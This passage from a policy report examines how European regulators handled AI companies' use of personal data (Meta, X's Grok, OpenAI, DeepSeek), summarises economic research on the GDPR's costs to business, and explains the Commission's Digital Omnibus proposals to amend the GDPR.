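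Under the Rome court's reading, a company under investigation can move its case to another country by establishing itself there before the regulator decides. OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary four days after the bug and six days before the block. The court made no finding about why, and OpenAI was growing so fast in Europe that it had other reasons to want an office there.

### Meta pauses its training

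In March 2024 Meta said it would bring its assistant, Meta AI, to Europe. It planned to train its models on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, using legitimate interest as its legal basis and letting people object. In June, shortly before the training was due to start, the Irish regulator, the DPC, asked Meta to wait, and Meta agreed.

Meta publicly called the request "a step backwards for European innovation". It said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product, so it would not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being. In July it said it would also withhold its next models that handled images and text, because European regulation was unpredictable. In September Meta and dozens of other companies and researchers, including Ericsson and Spotify, signed an open letter describing regulators' decisions as "fragmented and unpredictable".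 They warned that Europe would fall further behind in AI and asked for quick, consistent decisions that would let companies train on European data.

Meta's claim about local data did not hold up well. It launched Meta AI in Europe in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts. That training might have improved the product, but Meta evidently thought it was good enough to release without it.

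The complaint about fragmentation was better founded. PPC Land cites an analysis of 19 sets of guidance and regulatory actions, which found that authorities seemed to agree on AI training but differed deeply over which legal grounds allowed it. The DPC had made the same complaint on 4 September, two weeks before the open letter, when it asked the EDPB for an opinion and said that national authorities had no common position. The letter therefore can't have prompted the request, though Meta's objections in June might have. The DPC also had its own reason to ask, because other authorities had repeatedly overruled it in earlier cases about Meta.

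### The EDPB's opinion

The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. National regulators have to take the opinion into account when they judge individual cases, but it does not ban or approve any particular model.

The EDPB refused to accept as a general rule that finished models are anonymous. Some companies had hoped for such a rule because it would put their models outside the GDPR. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question. The company must provide evidence, such as documentation of how it limited the data it collected and how well the model resists attacks.

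The EDPB was more accommodating on the legal basis for training, confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interest if they pass the three-step test. Where people's rights seem to outweigh the company's interest, the company can try to shift the balance with safeguards beyond those the law already requires.

The EDPB also considered what should happen to a model after unlawful training. If the model still contains personal data, another company that wants to use it should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This could help developers a great deal, because Nodwell could keep selling its chatbot even if a regulator penalised the company for the training. How much it helps depends on how strictly regulators apply the test for anonymity.

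The EDPB did not address the hardest question, how a company can train on millions of posts without breaking the ban on processing sensitive data. It repeated the 2023 judgment and said regulators should bear it in mind. The Commission has since proposed adding a clause on AI to the GDPR.

The EDPB wrote in the opinion that the GDPR "encourages responsible innovation" and supports the freedom to conduct a business. But it did not argue that Europe was falling behind or that regulators should be lenient as a result. Companies' commercial interests mattered because the three-step test already requires regulators to weigh them. In October 2024, the EU's highest court had confirmed in a Dutch case that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate.

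### Meta resumes

After the opinion, Meta improved its notices to users and its objection form, removed some identifying details from the training data and added filters to the model's answers. The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) *DPC statement on Meta AI* records that other European authorities gave feedback and that Meta adopted significant measures. In *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, ICLE, a law and economics think tank, took the statement to imply that the DPC did not object to Meta's use of legitimate interest. Meta began training on 27 May 2025. It had to report back to the DPC that October, according to Kroet (2025), *Meta's AI tool's better, but we're still watching it, says Irish watchdog*.

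In Germany, Hamburg's data protection authority took the first step towards an emergency order of its own, then dropped it so that European regulators could act together. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May, after a preliminary assessment. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative, and gave weight to people's option to object. It also read the ban on processing sensitive data narrowly.

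The Cross-Border Data Forum gives the regulator too much credit when it says the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. Meta still trained on adults' public posts without asking them first, and relied on the legal ground it had chosen in 2024. Europeans gained nearly a year's delay, better information and an easier way to refuse.

Meta made its economic argument before the regulators decided, but none of their published reasons relied on it. The GDPR allowed the outcome anyway, since it had included legitimate interest from the start. The argument may still have affected how quickly regulators acted or how hard they pressed for consent instead of a right to object, but only internal documents could settle that. No earlier decision had required consent for this kind of training, so this isn't a clear case of erosion.

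### X and Grok

In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to make X stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers against an AI company before. X called the order unwarranted and complained that the DPC was singling it out, but it suspended the use of the posts within days. It agreed in September to make the suspension permanent, which ended the court case.

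The DPC treated X more harshly than Meta, but X had been using the data since May, whereas Meta had halted its plans before using any data. In April 2025, the DPC opened a full inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok.

In early 2026 journalists reported that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and that the images were appearing on X. X restricted the feature in January under pressure from several governments. In February the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had a legal ground for using people's data in this way, whether it had designed the feature to protect them and whether it had assessed the risks beforehand, as the GDPR requires for high-risk uses. By then the Commission was running five large investigations into X, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action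 against Big Tech*.

X also released an AI agent called Grok Bot, which gathered information about people other than its user. In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training on that information, and X confirmed that it had paused, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a Politico report. The DPC did not publicly give competitiveness as a reason for holding back in any of these cases.

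### Supervision without formal decisions

Most of the AI work of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) never leads to an inquiry. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss a product with DPC staff before launch. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* puts the number of AI products and services discussed this way at about 180 between 2021 and 2025. LinkedIn, for example, told the DPC in March 2025 that it wanted to start training AI on its European members' data that November. The DPC identified several risks and made recommendations, according to its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025).

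This approach can prevent harm that a fine would only punish years later. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had planned to train AI on private messages that their agents and similar tools could read. The companies have now promised not to. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training "a serious intrusion" for both the user and the people who wrote to them, and says it breaks the GDPR. The statement doesn't name the companies, so people can't tell whether their own messages were at risk or check whether the promise holds.

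Informal supervision also makes leniency hard to detect. Outsiders usually see neither the company's first plan nor the regulator's full advice, and nobody can appeal against a recommendation. Without that information, outsiders can give a commissioner's past too much weight. PPC Land reports that Niamh Sweeney, appointed in 2025 as Ireland's third data protection commissioner, had spent nearly eight years at Meta. But she took up the post in October, five months after Meta resumed AI training, so her appointment can't explain that outcome.

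The Cross-Border Data Forum wondered in March 2026 whether a "don't harm innovation" mood had quietly reached regulators. Apart from the Garante, no European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although Spain, Poland, France and several German states had all opened investigations in 2023. According to the Rome court's full reasons, published that May, other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland once it became the lead authority. That is a simpler explanation for some of the missing decisions, but it doesn't explain why Ireland had published none two years later.

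Regulators now often talk about innovation. In its annual report for 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) wrote that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist". A regulator can believe this and still be strict, as the DPC was over private messages, so the phrase is better evidence of political pressure on regulators than of any particular concession.

### Whether Chinese companies got harsher treatment

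DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they got it, what legal ground they had and whether they stored it in China. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop using Italians' data and opened an investigation. The reasons it gave concerned data protection, not espionage or competition. Australia and Taiwan, by contrast, soon barred DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds.

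The block on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, whereas ChatGPT had returned after about four weeks. OpenAI had negotiated and changed its product, while DeepSeek denied that the GDPR applied. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web, also refused to cooperate and told the Garante that the GDPR did not cover it. In 2022 the Garante fined it €20 million, banned it from using Italians' data and ordered it to delete what it had. These cases suggest that the companies' conduct mattered more than their nationality, though three cases are too few to rule out bias against Chinese companies.

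Ireland's record does not show a clear preference either. TikTok's fine over access to Europeans' data from China was less than half of Meta's fine over data transfers to the United States. The DPC also fined Google €403 million in September 2026 over its use of location data (The Irish Times, *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches*, 2026).

The Data Privacy Framework gave American companies one large advantage, and it spared Meta from having to stop its data transfers to the United States. China has no such arrangement with the EU, so TikTok had to fight the order to stop its transfers in court. By June 2026 a ruling had led the DPC to reconsider the ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). In June 2025 Berlin's regulator also reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google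 as illegal because of its data transfers to China. A similar American app could have relied on the Data Privacy Framework if its developer had joined.

The United States had earned some of this advantage by making concessions on surveillance, but the Commission also had a strong commercial reason to approve the framework. If trade interests led to unequal treatment, they did so mainly through the Commission's adequacy decisions, which national regulators can't overturn.

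## What research says about the GDPR's cost to business

When Meta and other companies warned in 2024 that Europe was falling behind in AI, they assumed that strict data protection holds an economy back. Economists have been testing that assumption since the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Anyone who wants to loosen the law to make Europe more competitive needs four claims to be true:

1. The GDPR raised companies' costs or reduced their income.
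2. Companies therefore invested less or launched fewer new products.
3. The loss was large enough to explain much of the gap between Europe and its rivals.
4. Loosening the law would recover the loss.

Researchers have good evidence on costs and mixed evidence on investment and new products. They have very little evidence on the gap with rivals or on what looser rules would achieve.

### How economists isolate the GDPR's effect

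Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. A simple example is a study by Lukic, Miller and Skiera, one of 31 GDPR studies surveyed in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024). They counted trackers, the hidden tools on websites that record what visitors do.

| Average trackers per website | Before the GDPR | After | Change |
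|---|---|---|---|
| Websites under the GDPR | 12 | 19 | +7 |
| Comparison websites | 12 | 21 | +9 |
| Difference | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Tracking increased on websites under the GDPR, but it increased more on websites elsewhere. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, the GDPR reduced tracking by two trackers per website, or about 10 percent.

That assumption can fail if something else affected only one group. The GDPR may also have changed the comparison group, since some American websites adopted European practices for all their visitors. In that case, the method would understate the law's effect. The results are also relative, so a "26 percent fall" in Europe could simply mean that Europe grew more slowly than the United States.

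### How much costs rose

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on costs. It uses a large cloud-computing company's records on about 37,000 customers to compare firms that used only European data centres with similar firms that used only American ones. By the GDPR's second year, the firms using European centres were storing 26 percent less data and doing 15 percent less computing, relative to those using American ones. Manufacturers cut back as well as software companies, so the effect went beyond cookie banners.

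Demirer and colleagues first estimated how firms respond when cloud prices change. They then calculated that data would have had to become 22 percent more expensive, on average, to produce the shift they saw. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, has used an earlier version of this figure to argue for reform.

But data is a small part of what most firms spend, so total production costs rose by only 0.62 percent in software, 0.16 percent in services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing. The increase across these industries came to €18.1 billion a year. If Nodwell, the imaginary sleep-app company, spent €500 million a year on production, a 0.62 percent rise would add about €3 million.

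These figures exclude multinationals and fixed costs, such as redesigning computer systems or employing a data protection officer. Most evidence on fixed costs comes from company surveys, whose estimates vary enormously. Decarolis and Firullo (2025), in *Unlocking growth*, cite an average of $15.8 million for each of America's 500 largest companies to prepare for the GDPR, and $550,000 for smaller firms. They acknowledge that systematic evidence on these direct costs is limited.

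Chen, Frey and Presidente, whose work Yun summarises, used company accounts from 61 countries and estimated that the GDPR reduced affected companies' profits by 8 percent and their sales by 2 percent. A tiny rise in costs can cause a much larger percentage fall in profit. For example, a software company with sales of €100 million and a profit of €8 million has costs of €92 million. If those costs rose by 0.62 percent, it would lose about 7 percent of its profit. For manufacturers, the estimated fall in profit is still much larger than the cost estimate from Demirer and colleagues would imply, perhaps because they left out fixed costs.

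The exact amount is therefore uncertain, but the claim that the GDPR raised costs is well supported.

### Venture investment

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used funding deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018 to study whether investors became less willing to fund European start-ups. After the GDPR took effect, the EU had 17.6 percent fewer deals a week relative to the United States, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller. From this the paper estimated that the youngest start-ups would create between 3,604 and 29,819 fewer jobs, a range too wide to show much more than the direction of the effect.

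The same month, the think tank ITIF said in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) that this investment had dropped by more than 50 percent since the GDPR. Combining the two estimates gives a drop of about half, but only relative to the United States. European investment may not have fallen at all if American investment was growing fast enough. The study also covered only four months under the new law.

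Jia, Jin and Wagman published a longer version in 2021, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, with data from January 2014 to April 2019. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), reports a relative fall of 26.1 percent in monthly deals, and about 31 percent for start-ups that relied heavily on data. The results were similar when the researchers compared Europe with the rest of the world, so an American boom can't be the whole explanation. Most of the effect came after the law began to apply in 2018, not after the EU adopted it in 2016.

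The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six. Investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law, in which case some of the missing deals were only delayed. The data stop eleven months after the GDPR took effect, which is too early to show whether the decline lasted.

A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), has a stronger design. It compares industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little, on both sides of the Atlantic. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a general loss of confidence in the European economy. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no EU ones fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. These data also end in 2019.

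Some of this research had outside backing. Wagman received support for the 2018 paper from an organisation called Data Catalyst, and he and Jia thank it again in the June 2025 version of the transatlantic study (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Data Catalyst's research arm, DCI, publicised the venture findings as evidence that the GDPR hurts European growth, though it conceded that the long-run effects were unclear. The funding is a reason to look for independent confirmation, though it does not make the estimates wrong. Yun's survey includes some such confirmation. Kircher and Foerderer compared American app start-ups affected by the GDPR with unaffected ones, and found that the affected ones raised less money and were more likely to close.

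### The missing apps

The most dramatic estimate of lost innovation comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store offered 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017, and that number fell by nearly a third within a year. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent.

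Janßen and colleagues argue that many of the apps the GDPR deterred would have been useful, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they could, the GDPR would have deterred only the weak ones. But the number of new apps that became popular fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

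The study by Janßen and colleagues has no proper comparison group. The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever the developer is, so the researchers had trouble finding apps that the law did not affect. They relied mainly on comparing what happened before and after it took effect.

Two privacy researchers, Kollnig and Binns, argued in a 2022 response from the University of Oxford that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it then began the first large removal of outdated apps in the store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps from its store, and the total number there barely changed that spring. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent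 of the Play Store's revenue, which makes it hard to believe that a European law caused the loss of a third of the world's Android apps.

This objection is convincing for the figure on apps that left, but weaker for the figure on new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the 47 percent fall was due to the law and how much to a crowded market that fewer people wanted to enter anyway.

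### Small companies lost most

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) examines visits to 6,387 popular websites in 13 countries. Relative to a comparison group, weekly visits to websites covered by the GDPR were down 4.9 percent three months after it took effect and 10 percent after 18 months. The smallest tenth of websites lost 21 percent of their visits and the largest tenth lost 9 percent, while some groups in between lost 6 or 7 percent. About a quarter of the websites gained visits, so some traffic probably moved between sites.

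Traffic figures can overstate the fall in visits, because people who refuse tracking may disappear from a website's records while still visiting it. In a different sample, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver found an 11.7 percent fall in recorded page views, but estimated that the real fall was between zero and 8.1 percent. Miller and colleagues checked their own figures against data that did not depend on users' consent and got a similar result, but they still treat their estimate as an upper limit.

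The websites may have lost visitors because they could no longer target advertising as precisely, or because people became more wary. Annoyance at cookie banners is a less likely cause, because it should have made more people leave a site as soon as they arrived, and Miller and colleagues found no increase in such visits.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg examined the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. According to Yun's summary, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers after the GDPR. They mostly dropped the smaller ones, and market concentration, a measure of how far a few companies dominate, rose by 17 percent. A website that has to answer for every company it shares data with has good reason to keep the large, well-known suppliers and drop the rest. Similarly, a 2024 study cited by Decarolis and Firullo found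 that apps in the five main European markets cut their use of ready-made software components from companies other than Google.

Chen, Frey and Presidente found a similar pattern in profits. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much as the average firm, while the largest ones lost nothing. Many of the largest are American, so the GDPR may have helped some of the rivals that European politicians worry about. This is a good reason to lighten the duties on small firms or enforce the rules more strictly against large ones. It does little to justify loosening the rules for everyone, which would give companies that gained from the GDPR the same relief as those that lost.

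Large companies sometimes make the opposite complaint. The executives and specialists whom Decarolis and Firullo interviewed said that many small firms don't comply, which leaves bigger competitors to bear the full cost. Amazon paid for that research while it was contesting its fine in Luxembourg. Both complaints can be true, since small firms that comply may pay more in proportion to their size than large ones do, while other small firms avoid the cost by ignoring the law.

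### Gains in privacy, and effects that faded

Garrett Johnson, who worked on the supplier study, has also reviewed the economic research on the GDPR. In a passage Yun quotes, Johnson concludes that the research has "largely—though not universally—documented harms to firms", along with some objective improvements in privacy. Yun is more critical and calls the law "a cautionary tale", but Yun's survey also includes evidence of better privacy and several studies that found no harm. Zhuo and colleagues, for instance, found no effect on internet networks' agreements to exchange traffic.

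The privacy gains were modest. European news sites had 22 percent fewer third-party cookies shortly after the GDPR took effect than shortly before. Janßen and colleagues found that apps asked for less sensitive access to people's phones, though this partly continued an earlier trend. On one travel website, the number of tracking cookies fell by 12.5 percent because some customers refused them, and the company could still predict purchases about as well as before. Cookie banners slowly became more compliant. However, a German survey found no increase in trust in the organisations that collect data.

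Some effects wore off within months. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many outside suppliers as before the GDPR, although their use of advertising suppliers did not recover. News sites that depended on European readers ended up publishing as much and attracting as many visitors as American ones.

Companies may have found cheaper ways to comply, or they may have returned to their earlier practices. Lefrere and colleagues, who studied the news sites, suspected that some were relying on legitimate interest to keep collecting data. If so, the cost to business fell because personal data was less protected. Other effects grew, including the losses of website traffic and the reduction in data storage, so the costs were not all temporary.

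### Whether the GDPR explains Europe's gap

The €18.1 billion that Demirer and colleagues estimated is about 0.1 percent of the EU's annual output of about €18 trillion. Output per person in the United States exceeds the EU's by a far larger percentage, and did before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Even if fixed costs made the true burden five times as large, it would explain very little of the difference.

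American companies also dominated the internet well before the GDPR. Few European companies complied with Europe's earlier data protection law, so it is unlikely to have held them back.

A large loss would therefore have to come from innovation that the GDPR prevented. This is plausible in principle, because one missing company the size of Spotify would matter more than thousands of failed apps. But the venture studies follow investment for only about a year after the GDPR, and the largest estimate for apps depends on a model and lacks a comparison group. Most of the research also compares Europe with the United States, so it offers little evidence about competition with China.

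The studies also largely predate generative AI. An interviewee at a global technology company told Decarolis and Firullo that the company had been training models on American users' data for nearly a year, but that the privacy rules had kept it from starting in Europe. The GDPR may hinder AI development more than it hindered online retail. If so, figures from 2018 and 2019 understate the present cost, though they can't be used to estimate by how much.

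### Whether looser rules would recover the loss

None of these studies observed a country loosening a law like the GDPR. Britain's 2025 changes are the closest to a test, but the government expected little gain from them, and it is too early to measure their effects.

Removing a rule does not necessarily undo its effects. Companies can't get back what they spent on new systems in 2018, and they would have to pay lawyers again to interpret an amended law. Researchers have also mostly measured the combined effect of the GDPR's requirements. The 22 percent rise in the cost of data includes the effects of stricter security, record-keeping, requests from customers and the risk of fines, so exempting a company from record-keeping would reverse an unknown part of that rise.

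Decarolis and Firullo's interviewees said their largest continuing expense was working out what the law required. If so, clearer guidance could save companies money without reducing anyone's protection. The two economists recommend better coordination among regulators, simpler certification for low-risk firms and limits on repetitive requests from individuals. They argue against reopening the GDPR for major amendments, partly because that would create uncertainty and add costs. Amazon funded the paper, which makes their preference for modest changes more persuasive than a call for deregulation would have been.

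Any judgment about reform also depends on what privacy is worth, which these studies rarely measure. Demirer and colleagues measured the cost of storing less data but not the benefit to people whose records thieves could no longer steal. Decarolis and Firullo say that estimating the effect on consumers is "arguably the most important exercise" in this field, but very hard. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed 125 studies of EU data protection law and found that most relied on people's own accounts or on public information. They warn against declaring the whole law a success or a failure based on research into one part of it, such as consent.

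Researchers also know little about whether companies respond to the text of the law or to its enforcement. Demirer and colleagues found that firms cut their data storage by a further 6 percentage points in countries with stricter regulators, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. They measured strictness with a 2008 survey of companies' opinions because they knew of no index of actual enforcement. Miller and colleagues found that the loss of website visits was greatest seven to nine months after the GDPR took effect, around the time the French regulator fined Google €50 million. That suggests enforcement mattered, though the timing could be a coincidence.

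Whether companies respond mostly to the GDPR's text or to its enforcement would affect the choice between changing the law and enforcing it less. If they respond mostly to the text, lenient enforcement reduces people's protection and saves companies little. If they respond mostly to enforcement, leniency could lower their costs without a vote in any legislature, but people would lose protection they are still entitled to by law.

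## From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus, 2024–2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the first substantial rewriting of the GDPR since the EU adopted it, arguing that Europe's economy needed a looser data protection law. In 2012 it had argued that a strict one would help the economy. The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which also amends the AI Act. The AI Act changes are already law, but the changes to data and privacy rules are not. National governments agreed on their position on the data and privacy rules only on 21 October 2026, after removing several of the main changes and then restoring one on AI training. The European Parliament still had no position in early December.

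### What Draghi said about data rules

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, to explain why Europe was falling behind economically. Draghi's *The Future of European Competitiveness* (September 2024) traced much of the productivity gap with the United States to Europe's weak technology sector. Most of its remedies concerned investment, energy and capital markets. Data protection took up a small part of the report.

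Draghi argued that limits on storing and using data made compliance expensive and kept European firms from assembling the large datasets that AI training needs. American companies gather such data privately, and China can do it through the state. Draghi also complained that EU countries applied the GDPR differently and that it overlapped with the AI Act. He recommended fairly mild changes, which were to simplify the rules, apply them more uniformly and remove the overlaps.

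The evidence for this part of the Draghi report was thin. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, or about ten regulators per country, but these counts don't show what any one rule costs. His point about AI datasets was plausible, but he did not measure how much European AI companies had lost.

In September 2025, two months before the Omnibus, Draghi said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones, and called for "radical" simplification. The figure came from an early version of the cloud-computing study by Demirer and colleagues, who found a far smaller rise in firms' total production costs.

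### How the Commission came to reopen the GDPR

In January 2025 the Commission promised to cut companies' administrative costs by at least a quarter. The next month it announced that it would withdraw its proposed ePrivacy Regulation because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated. The Commission had proposed the regulation in 2017 to replace the 2002 directive on cookies and confidential communications. Eight years of deadlock are enough to explain the withdrawal, even without new concerns about competitiveness. The 2002 directive stayed in force, so nobody lost existing protection, but the cookie rules still needed updating.

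The Commission put its new cookie rules into the Digital Omnibus, which it published on 19 November 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission's omnibus packages would "get rid of regulatory clutter", according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* reports the Commission's position that it was leaving the core of the GDPR intact.

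*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. That covers the whole package, including changes to the AI Act and to rules on industrial data, so the GDPR's share is smaller. Even if companies saved all of it in a single year, it would be about 0.03 percent of the EU's annual output. The British government's estimate of the gains from its own reform had been similarly small. The larger hope was that looser rules would produce European AI companies able to compete with American ones, but this benefit was not quantified.

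The Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and effects on people's rights that normally accompanies a major EU law. Governments later cited the missing assessment to oppose both a new definition of personal data, which would have helped companies, and a plan to let people refuse cookies once in their browser, which would have helped users.

The competitiveness argument came before the decision, and the Commission relied on it. Thierry Breton, a former commissioner responsible for digital policy, pointed instead to American pressure, saying that "no one is fooled over the transatlantic origin" of the attempt to dismantle EU rules, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. But Draghi's report came out before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, so the case for changing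 the rules did not start with the tariff threats. Those threats may have made the Commission bolder or quicker, but no public document shows that they did, and the browser plan threatened the tracking that American advertising companies depend on.

### The main changes

*A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes. The Omnibus contains plenty of administrative simplification. A common form for reporting data breaches would save companies work without reducing people's protection, as would one EU list of high-risk uses of data in place of 27 national ones.

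Other changes affect what people can expect from a company that has their data. The Council's positions in the table come from its October mandate, except those marked "June", which come from an earlier draft.

| Subject | Law now | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identifiable person | Not personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if others can | Definition unchanged; new article on data with names replaced by codes |
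| AI training | Legitimate interest allowed if a company passes the three-step test | New Article 88c naming AI as a possible legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object | Similar article, now 88bis, referring to the existing right to object |
| Sensitive data in AI | Banned, with a few exceptions | New exception for leftover sensitive data that the company tried to avoid | Exception kept, with more safeguards |
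| Access requests | Company may refuse if "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | May also refuse if the person wants the data for purposes other than data protection | June: may refuse if it can show abusive intent; easier standard of proof under discussion |
| Cookies | Consent unless strictly necessary | More exceptions; choices set once in the browser | More exceptions; no browser setting |
| Breach reports | To the regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Only if a high risk is likely; 96 hours; one EU portal | June: only if a high risk is likely, 96 hours. October: national portals |

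The extra 24 hours for breach reports matter less than the higher threshold. If Nodwell, the imaginary sleep-app company, leaked a few thousand email addresses, it would probably have to tell the regulator under the current rule, but might not under the new one. One such leak may do little harm, but a regulator that never hears of minor breaches can't see when a company has had a dozen of them.

The new definition would have had wider effects, because none of the GDPR applies to data outside the definition. Suppose Nodwell replaces its users' names with code numbers, keeps the key and sells the records to a broker. The broker can't tell who user 48213 is, although it knows when she sleeps and roughly where she lives. Under the Commission's text, the records would not be personal data for the broker, so the GDPR would not require the broker to keep them secure. If the broker sold them to a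 company that could identify her, the GDPR would apply again, but only to that company.

The Commission presented this as clarifying a 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the German law firm Noerr, calls the approach right in principle. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions use data, thought the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

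The Council's alternative also draws on the judgment. The new Article 29a in the June draft recognises that coding data can make people unidentifiable to outsiders, and provides for an opinion from the EDPB, the board of national regulators, on when it does. The Commission had wanted the power to set the criteria itself. The dispute was therefore partly about whether independent regulators or a political body should decide which data the GDPR covers.

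### An old post as training data

In 2011 a woman wrote on a social network, under her own name, that she had stopped sleeping after she began taking lithium. In 2027 a company wants to train a general chatbot on millions of old posts, including hers.

Her post is personal data under all three versions, because it carries her name. Replacing the name with a code might not change that, since anyone who finds the original post by searching for its wording would see who wrote it.

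The company also needs a legal ground. Today it can rely on legitimate interest if it passes the three-step test, in which her reasonable expectations in 2011 count against it. The Commission's Article 88c would confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest "where appropriate", though her rights could still outweigh it. It would also give her an unconditional right to object, so the company would have to leave out her post if she asked. The Council's version refers to the existing right, which protects her less because she has to give reasons connected with her own situation and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

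The mention of lithium makes the post health data. The company could argue that she had clearly chosen to make it public, but that argument would not cover a post about her brother's illness. Both new versions would let the company train on a dataset containing such posts, provided it had tried to keep them out and removed those it found. If removing them would mean rebuilding the model, the company could instead stop the model from revealing them. Either version would solve the problem of sensitive data in large web collections, which the EDPB left open in 2024.

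The exception would not help Nodwell train a chatbot on insomnia, because it covers only sensitive data that the developer doesn't need, and Nodwell needs posts about health. It would mainly benefit companies that build general models from very large datasets, and most of the leading companies are American or Chinese.

In practice the woman has to learn about the training in time to object. People who left the network years ago may never see a notice, and neither version of the AI clause guarantees that they will.

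### Access requests at work

The GDPR lets people see the data that organisations hold about them. Companies say that some people use this right to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute, or to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. This concern has some basis, since many complaints about access requests in Ireland arise from other disputes, such as one with an employer.

But a dispute with an employer can be a good reason to request one's data. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org about a study by the European Trade Union Institute. The researchers concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights, and the article warns that misuse of data at work could become harder to uncover. If a driver suspended by the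 app requested his data to find out why, Uber could argue that the request had nothing to do with data protection.

Cyprus, which chaired the Council's negotiations in the first half of 2026, removed the broad wording about other purposes. Its drafts required the company to show that the person had an abusive intention, for instance because they had offered to drop the request in return for a benefit. That deals with the clearest abuses without affecting the drivers' requests. Some governments wanted "reasonable grounds to believe" to be enough. Cyprus objected that this would affect people's rights and didn't match recent judgments, but left the wording in brackets for ministers' officials to discuss.

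### The cookie plan that governments removed

Campaigners welcomed one part of the Omnibus, the Commission's plan to let people refuse tracking once, in the browser, and require websites to respect that choice instead of showing a banner. Sites would have had to wait at least six months before asking again. News publishers and other media would have been exempt from the browser signal.

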